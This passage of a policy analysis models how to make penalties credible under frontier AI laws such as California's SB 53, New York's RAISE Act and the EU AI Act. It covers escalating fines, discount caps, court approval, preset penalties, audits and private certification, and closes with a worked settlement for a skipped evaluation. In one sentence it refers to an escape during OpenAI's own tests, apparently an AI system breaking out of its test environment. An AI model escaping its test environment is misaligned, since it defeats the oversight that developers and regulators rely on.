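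These figures come from a simulation and depend on how much plants differ. In the working paper, removing escalation raised damage by 167% when plants' costs could vary, but by only about 21% when the model gave every plant the same costs. The model with varying costs fits the data on repeated investment better, so the larger figure is more believable, though uncertain. Making escalation steeper by doubling the fines for high-priority violators cut damage by less than 3%.

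Frontier developers seem well suited to such a system because there are few of them and they release models repeatedly. New York's RAISE Act already sets higher fines for repeat violations, but heavier scrutiny might matter more to a large developer. A developer caught skipping a test could face an outside audit of every release until it had completed two without a breach.

Permanently labeling companies as habitual offenders is dangerous when inspectors can make errors. Cason and Gangadharan note that adding a third group, which habitual offenders can never leave, can greatly reduce violations. But if inspectors sometimes misclassify a compliant company, every company eventually ends up in that group.

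### Limits on discounts

Escalation achieves little if a company can bargain the higher penalty back down, so some rules set a minimum for settlements. In the original compliance example, the full sanction was 100, and a breach became profitable once bargaining brought it below 75. Capping discounts at 20% would keep the sanction S at 80 or more and still leave some room to settle.

The European Commission already works this way with price-fixing cartels. Since 2008 it has offered a fixed 10% reduction in fines to companies that admit their part in a cartel and accept a shorter procedure. The Commission still finds an infringement and imposes a fine. Because the reduction is fixed, a company can't gain much more from settling by having better negotiators.

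American sentencing guidelines, introduced in 1987, limited judges' discretion rather than prosecutors'. Reinganum's *Sentencing guidelines, judicial discretion and plea bargaining* models why a commission that writes guidelines would choose a harsher sentence than a judge would, even if both want every sentence to fit the crime. In the model, only the defendant knows how serious the offence was. He offers to plead guilty in return for a particular sentence, and the prosecutor either accepts or goes to trial. A trial only sometimes reveals how serious the offence was.

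In the model, defendants in more serious cases are more likely to reach a plea bargain, so the cases that go to trial are milder than average. Suppose 50 defendants deserve a sentence of 100 and another 50 deserve 40. If 40 of the first group and 20 of the second plead guilty, the average deserved sentence is 55 among the 40 who go to trial, compared with 70 among all 100 defendants. When a trial leaves it unclear how serious a case is, a sensible judge imposes 55. Defendants foresee this and offer to accept only lower sentences in their plea bargains.

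A commission that sets the sentence before any bargaining can take this effect into account. It chooses a sentence above 55, which is too harsh for the average defendant at trial but leads the other defendants to make higher plea offers. The share of cases that go to trial doesn't change. Reinganum notes that this matches the US Sentencing Commission's finding that the guidelines and the court ruling that upheld them added about eight months to the average sentence, while the plea rate stayed between 85% and 88%. Other changes to the law around the same time make the eight-month figure less certain.

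The conclusion depends on who makes the offer. If the prosecutor makes it, the best guideline can be either harsher or more lenient than the judge's choice. An attorney general may therefore need one rule when dictating terms to a small developer and another when facing a large developer's legal team.

Limits on discounts also tend to shift bargaining to the charges and the facts. Federal prosecutors could still reduce a sentence by reducing the charges, and they sometimes agreed with the defence on facts such as the weight of drugs involved. An attorney general who couldn't discount an SB 53 fine could allege one violation instead of ten. A penalty schedule would therefore need rules for counting violations as well as a fine for each one.

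A floor can also block sensible settlements of weak cases. Suppose the maximum penalty is $1 million, the state can discount it by at most 20%, and the state has a 30% chance of winning at trial. The developer would expect to pay $300,000 in fines if it went to trial, so it would refuse to settle for $800,000 unless its legal bills were very high. The state would then have to pay for a trial or drop the case.

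Research on mergers suggests how a minimum standard can improve the offers companies make. *Merger Policy with Merger Choice* (Nocke and Whinston, 2010) models companies that can choose among several possible mergers and an antitrust authority that sees only the one they propose. Companies tend to favour larger mergers because those bring them more profit for the same benefit to consumers. The best policy to announce in advance is to demand a larger consumer benefit from larger mergers. This means rejecting some mergers that would help consumers, but it makes companies more likely to propose one that helps consumers more. By analogy, the Commission could publish the minimum safeguards it would accept in a commitment decision, and set them higher for the largest developers.

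The bluntest limit on negotiation is a ban on repeat deals. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors that it generally disfavoured giving the same company successive agreements, but Boeing still got another deal, a non-prosecution agreement, in 2025. A statutory ban would be harder to ignore, but it could backfire, because an enforcer that wanted to avoid a trial might never declare that the company had broken its first deal.

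### Court approval and published terms

A judge who must approve a settlement doesn't save money by avoiding a trial, so the judge has less reason than the enforcer to accept a weak deal. The United Kingdom has required a judge's approval for deferred prosecution agreements since it introduced them in the Crime and Courts Act 2013. American judges have a much smaller role in these agreements.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
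|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | Whether the deal is in the interests of justice and its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate | Very little in a deferred prosecution agreement, and nothing in an ordinary non-prosecution agreement |
| What the public sees | Normally the terms and the judge's reasons | Deferred agreements filed in court, while non-prosecution agreements can stay private |
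| Who decides whether the company broke the deal | A judge | Usually the Justice Department |

A British judge reviews a deferred prosecution agreement twice, first during negotiations and again once the two sides have agreed. The fine must be broadly comparable to what a court would impose after a guilty plea. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016) that a judge could not reject such an agreement for being too lenient. The judge in Boeing's case thought the company's last deal failed to secure accountability but still dismissed the charge.

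Judicial approval can raise S by blocking the most generous deals, and other developers can learn what the rules mean from the judge's published reasons. But both parties before the judge want the deal, and nobody is assigned to argue against it. In 2017 a British court approved a 50% discount on Rolls-Royce's penalty in a bribery case because the company had cooperated so fully, even though it had not reported itself. Judges may also struggle to tell whether a promised AI evaluation is any good.

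No AI law requires a court to approve every settlement. California's attorney general needs a judge's approval for a settlement entered as a court judgment, but can also reach a private agreement before suing, as happened with OpenAI in 2025. The EU's Court of Justice can review a commitment decision only if someone entitled to challenge it does so after the Commission has made it.

### Penalties fixed in the settlement itself

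An enforcer is weakest after a company breaks its settlement, when a new deal looks easier than a trial. The first settlement can avoid this by setting the penalty for a breach, provided the enforcer can collect it without proving the original case. Microsoft's fine for failing to show the browser choice screen worked roughly this way, while the prosecutors in Boeing's case could only threaten a trial.

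If d is the chance that the enforcer discovers a broken promise, C is the cost of keeping the promise, and F is the preset penalty, the company keeps its promise when

**d × F > C**

If a promise costs a developer $30 million to keep, the preset penalty needed to deter a breach is more than $50 million if the enforcer would discover 60% of breaches, but only about $33 million if it would discover 90%. The developer could put the money in a bond at signing, so the enforcer would not have to sue for it. The developer could also agree in advance to extend the time limit for the original case and to let its admissions be used as evidence.

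American environmental settlements often set penalties in advance, usually a sum for each day a company is past a deadline. These penalties suit promises such as installing a filter by a certain date, which are as easy to check as Microsoft's.

A developer can also treat a preset penalty as a fee for breaking its commitment. If F is $50 million and delaying a release would cost $200 million, the developer will pay the penalty and release the model. The settlement therefore needs a remedy that removes the gain, such as taking the model off the market until the developer has finished the test. This lowers G and works even if the enforcer has badly underestimated what the lead was worth.

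Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for preset penalties, although a settlement under either could include them. Article 6 of the EU's implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen a case after a company breaks a commitment but doesn't require it to, and reopening carries no fixed fine.

### More than one enforcer

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules on general-purpose models each leave penalties to a single enforcer. A developer that wins that office's favour, or exhausts its budget, faces little further risk of a penalty under the law. Adding a second, independent enforcer can widen the gap between the chance of enforcement after a breach (p_b) and the chance of enforcement against a compliant developer (p_c). If each enforcer has a 30% chance of acting in the first case and a 5% chance in the second, the chance that at least one acts is 51% after a breach and just under 10%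 without one, so the gap grows from 25 percentage points to about 41.

The gap grows much less if both enforcers rely on the same news reports. It can even shrink if the second enforcer is careless. If the second enforcer acted against 60% of all companies regardless of guilt, the chances in this example would become 72% for guilty companies and 62% for innocent ones.

Private companies can enforce rules too. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2008) modeled private and public antitrust enforcement, assuming that companies are more likely than the government to know about a violation, but also more likely to use the law strategically, at consumers' expense. In their model, adding private suits always makes society better off if courts are accurate enough and the plaintiff receives the damages the defendant pays. An AI developer could learn of a rival's skipped tests from a former employee long before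 an attorney general did. But it could also sue just to delay the rival's release or obtain its documents, and courts have little experience judging safety tests.

When several enforcers can act on the same breach, they can punish it more than once and make settlement harder. Suppose a developer expects to lose 80 at trial against California and 30 to a second enforcer. It would pay California up to 80 to settle. But if settling requires an admission that raises its expected loss to the second enforcer from 30 to 60, it will pay California no more than 50. The usual remedy is for each enforcer to subtract from its penalty what the company has already paid for the same conduct. The US Justice Department has had a policy since 2018 of coordinating penalties with other authorities.

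Whistleblower rewards add employees as a source of information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers but doesn't pay them. A reward on the same scale would be at most $300,000 for a single violation, which might not tempt an engineer whose shares in the company are worth millions. A percentage reward would also pay nothing when an EU case ended in commitments without a fine.

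### Independent verification

Verification raises p_b by exposing breaches that cause no public incident. It can also lower p_c by giving a careful developer evidence that it kept its promise. In Franzoni's model, cheaper proof also lets the enforcer ask for more in a settlement.

The effect on undetected breaches could be large. In the earlier example of an enforcer that mostly waited for incidents, the gap between p_b and p_c was about 0.037. The gap would rise to 0.65 if auditors checked every release, detected 70% of skipped tests and wrongly accused 5% of compliant developers, and if the state acted on every finding. With a sanction of 100, the threat would then deter breaches worth up to 65 instead of 3.7, even without any loss of reputation. But with a $1 million fine, it would deter only breaches worth up to $650,000.

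An auditor who depends on the audited company for work has a reason to please it. In an earlier experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors often reported false readings just under the pollution limit when the plants chose and paid them. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and plants cut their pollution. An AI law could copy all three changes, but random assignment might be difficult because so few people can evaluate a frontier model.

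Auditors also need specific requirements to check. Outside certification did little to improve Responsible Care, whose codes set no limits on pollution, and an audit could easily confirm that an AI developer had followed a safety framework that required almost nothing. *Trust but Verify* treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California faces, and urges the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

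Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, while California and New York do not require them. The European Commission can evaluate models itself, which goes further than reading an auditor's report, but it has to choose to do so.

### Tougher enforcers and private certifiers

A legislature may be able to choose who enforces a law even when it can't bind the enforcer's decisions. In *Delegated Law Enforcement and Noncooperative Behavior*, Besanko and Spulber (1989) studied how to give an enforcement agency the right incentives, and the related question of how delegation changes the contest between the agency and potential offenders.

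The earlier inspection game shows why a legislature might want an enforcer who cares more about breaches than the legislature does. An inspection cost 10 and prevented harm of 40 if there was a breach, so the breach rate settled at 10/40, or 25%. If the legislature appoints an official who treats the harm as 80, the breach rate falls to 12.5%. The inspection rate stays at 50%, and the official doesn't have to raise it because developers expect inspections to continue even when breaches are rare. Measured by the legislature's own values, the average loss from inspections and breaches falls from 10 to 7.5.

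An enforcer with the right financial incentive may not need a tough temperament. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) considers a government that can commit only to the broad totals of its tax-audit policy, because outsiders can't verify the details of how it spends its audit budget. If the government delegates the audits to a manager and pays him according to those totals, it can do as well as if it could commit to every detail, which it can't do if it makes the audit decisions itself.

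Simple rewards can easily go wrong, however. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that relies on a monitor's count of detected offences. A monitor paid for each detection loses income when deterrence works, so it has a reason to want offending to continue. Choosing officials for toughness is also risky. Dharmapala, Garoupa and McAdams (2016), in *Punitive Police?*, identify conditions in which people with an unusually strong desire to punish choose law enforcement jobs. Such an official might pursue careful developers as well as careless ones, which would raise p_c.

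No current AI law creates an enforcer whose only job is to police frontier developers. The attorneys general of California and New York have many other duties. The Commission's AI Office also promotes AI development in Europe, so it may be more reluctant to impose a severe penalty than a separate enforcer would be.

Private certification would hand over the checking as well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort claims, meaning civil suits for damages, when customers misuse their models. Several certifiers would compete under government oversight, each using its own methods. They would assess whole companies because individual models change too quickly to be a good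 unit for regulation.

Certification that protects a developer from lawsuits gives it something valuable to lose. If that protection is worth 100 to the developer and breaking a commitment raises the chance of losing it from 5% to 50%, the breach adds 45 to its expected loss, without the government having to win a fine. But the threat of losing certification is weaker when the developer expects less liability. A developer that doesn't expect courts to hold it responsible for its customers' crimes would give up little by going without a certificate.

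Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, in which certifiers attract developers by asking less of them. Competition would still push certifiers to ask less, and a certifier would lose a paying client whenever it revoked a certificate. The government might also hesitate to revoke one, because doing so could expose a major supplier to ruinous lawsuits. Under the scheme, some victims would lose the right to sue.

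The legal protection also would not cover some recent failures, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during OpenAI's own tests and involved no misuse by a customer. Ball's certifiers could examine how a developer runs such tests, but the protection would not help the developer after an escape of that kind. *Trust but Verify* lists Ball, one of its advisers, as now working at OpenAI, though he wrote the proposal before he joined.

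### The cost of rigid rules

Rules that make the threat of enforcement more credible also limit regulators' freedom to respond sensibly. An automatic penalty punishes a developer that files a good report a day late. A published list of required tests doesn't cover dangers discovered after officials wrote it. Strict penalties for breaking their own safety frameworks give developers a reason to write vaguer ones.

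*Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) shows that an enforcer doesn't always gain from commitment. In the model, the enforcer can either announce a fixed level of investigation for every offence or see how serious an offence is before deciding how much to investigate. Catching the offender also undoes some of the harm. When the sanction is low, offenders hardly react to the announced level, so commitment wastes money. An enforcer that waits does better because offenders commit smaller offences to avoid attracting attention.

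Committing to an enforcement policy in advance works better than staying flexible when the cost of additional enforcement rises slowly. In that case, a flexible enforcer would investigate large offences intensely and small ones hardly at all, so offenders could gain a lot of leniency by making their offences slightly smaller.

The first result suggests that California has little to gain from committing to fully investigate every breach of SB 53 while fines stay at $1 million. The second could apply to the EU if the Commission builds a large technical staff. But the argument for waiting depends on the enforcer being able to see the offence and undo some of the damage. It is much weaker for a skipped test that nobody outside the company notices, or for stolen model weights that nobody can recover.

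Tolerating some violations can help an enforcer. Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* proposes that companies comply despite small fines because the regulator overlooks violations in some areas in exchange for more compliance in others, an alternative to Harrington's explanation. For instance, an attorney general might ignore a developer's late paperwork if the developer tightened the security of its test environments. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a bargain from favouritism unless the attorney general's office published it.

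The sensible compromise is probably to apply strict rules to a few promises that are important and easy to check. Legislators could require a short list of tests before every release, with fixed penalties for skipping one, and let a technical body update the list each year. Enforcers would keep full discretion over promises that go beyond the list, so developers would risk less by making ambitious promises.

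### The designs in current AI laws

The table compares what the three main laws themselves provide. A settlement could add some of the missing terms if the developer agreed.

| Design | Term it changes | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties that rise with the record | S | No fixed steps | $1 million, then $3 million | No fixed steps |
| Limit on discounts | S | None | None | None |
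| Court approval of every settlement | S | Not required | Not required | Not required, though the Court of Justice can review decisions |
| Preset penalty for a broken settlement | S | None | None | None, but the Commission can reopen the case |
| Several enforcers | p_b, p_c | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Commission only |
| Whistleblower rewards | p_b | None | None | None |
| Independent verification | p_b, p_c, S | No required audit | No required audit | Commission or its experts can evaluate models |
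| Enforcer dedicated to frontier AI | p_b, S | None | None | None, but the AI Office specialises in AI |
| Certification in return for liability protection | S | None | None | None, though signing the Code of Practice makes it easier to show compliance |

California and New York have mostly left these choices to their attorneys general. Larger maximum fines would make several of the designs more useful, because a cap on discounts or a percentage reward for informants has little effect when the full penalty is $1 million.

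### A settlement for a skipped evaluation

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test, before every release, whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. The developer skips the test and releases a model three weeks early, gaining $58 million, as in the earlier illustration. A breach costs it $10 million in reputation, and the gap between p_b and p_c is 0.4. The sanction has to exceed ($58 million − $10 million) / 0.4, or $120 million, to deter the next developer in the same position.

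An invented law sets a standard penalty of $200 million for a first breach of this kind and caps settlement discounts at 30%, so the developer has to pay at least $140 million. An outside auditor found the breach, so the developer gets no discount for reporting itself. The two sides agree on these terms:

| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The developer admits that it skipped the test and pays $140 million | Keeps S above $120 million and makes a later case easier to prove |
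| It stops offering the model until it has completed the test | Removes the danger, but earns no credit because the developer already owed the test |
| An evaluator chosen by the enforcer checks the next three releases, at a cost to the developer of $15 million | Raises the chance of detecting another skipped test to 95%, with a 2% chance of a false finding |
| Another skipped test costs $100 million from a bond, and the model comes off the market for as many days as the developer released it early | Makes a second breach unprofitable without a trial |
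| A late report costs $50,000 a day and has no other effect | Keeps small failures from reopening the case |
| The developer can replace the test with a better one if the evaluator agrees before the release | Lets the settlement adapt to new risks |
| A second breach within five years brings the full penalty, and two clean releases end the extra scrutiny | Applies Harrington's model, including the reward for good behaviour |
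| A judge approves the terms and publishes them without security details | Lets other developers see what a breach costs |

The developer has reason to accept. If it has an 80% chance of losing at trial and would spend $10 million on lawyers, it can expect a trial to cost $170 million, compared with $155 million for the fine and the evaluator. The enforcer also does better by settling. It would collect an average of $160 million at trial but spend $30 million, netting $130 million, compared with $140 million from the settlement.

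The preset penalty also deters the developer from skipping the test again, because doing so would raise its expected penalty by $93 million (0.93 × $100 million) for a gain of $58 million. If the enforcer has underestimated the value of a lead, taking the model off the market should still remove much of the gain.

California could not get these terms with SB 53 alone. The developer could be fined at most $1 million for the skipped test, so it would have no reason to pay $140 million or accept an evaluator for three releases. In the EU, the same developer could be fined up to $600 million, well above the $140 million penalty. But the AI Act provides for either binding commitments without a fine or a fine after a finding of infringement. It has no settlement procedure that combines an agreed fine with binding commitments.
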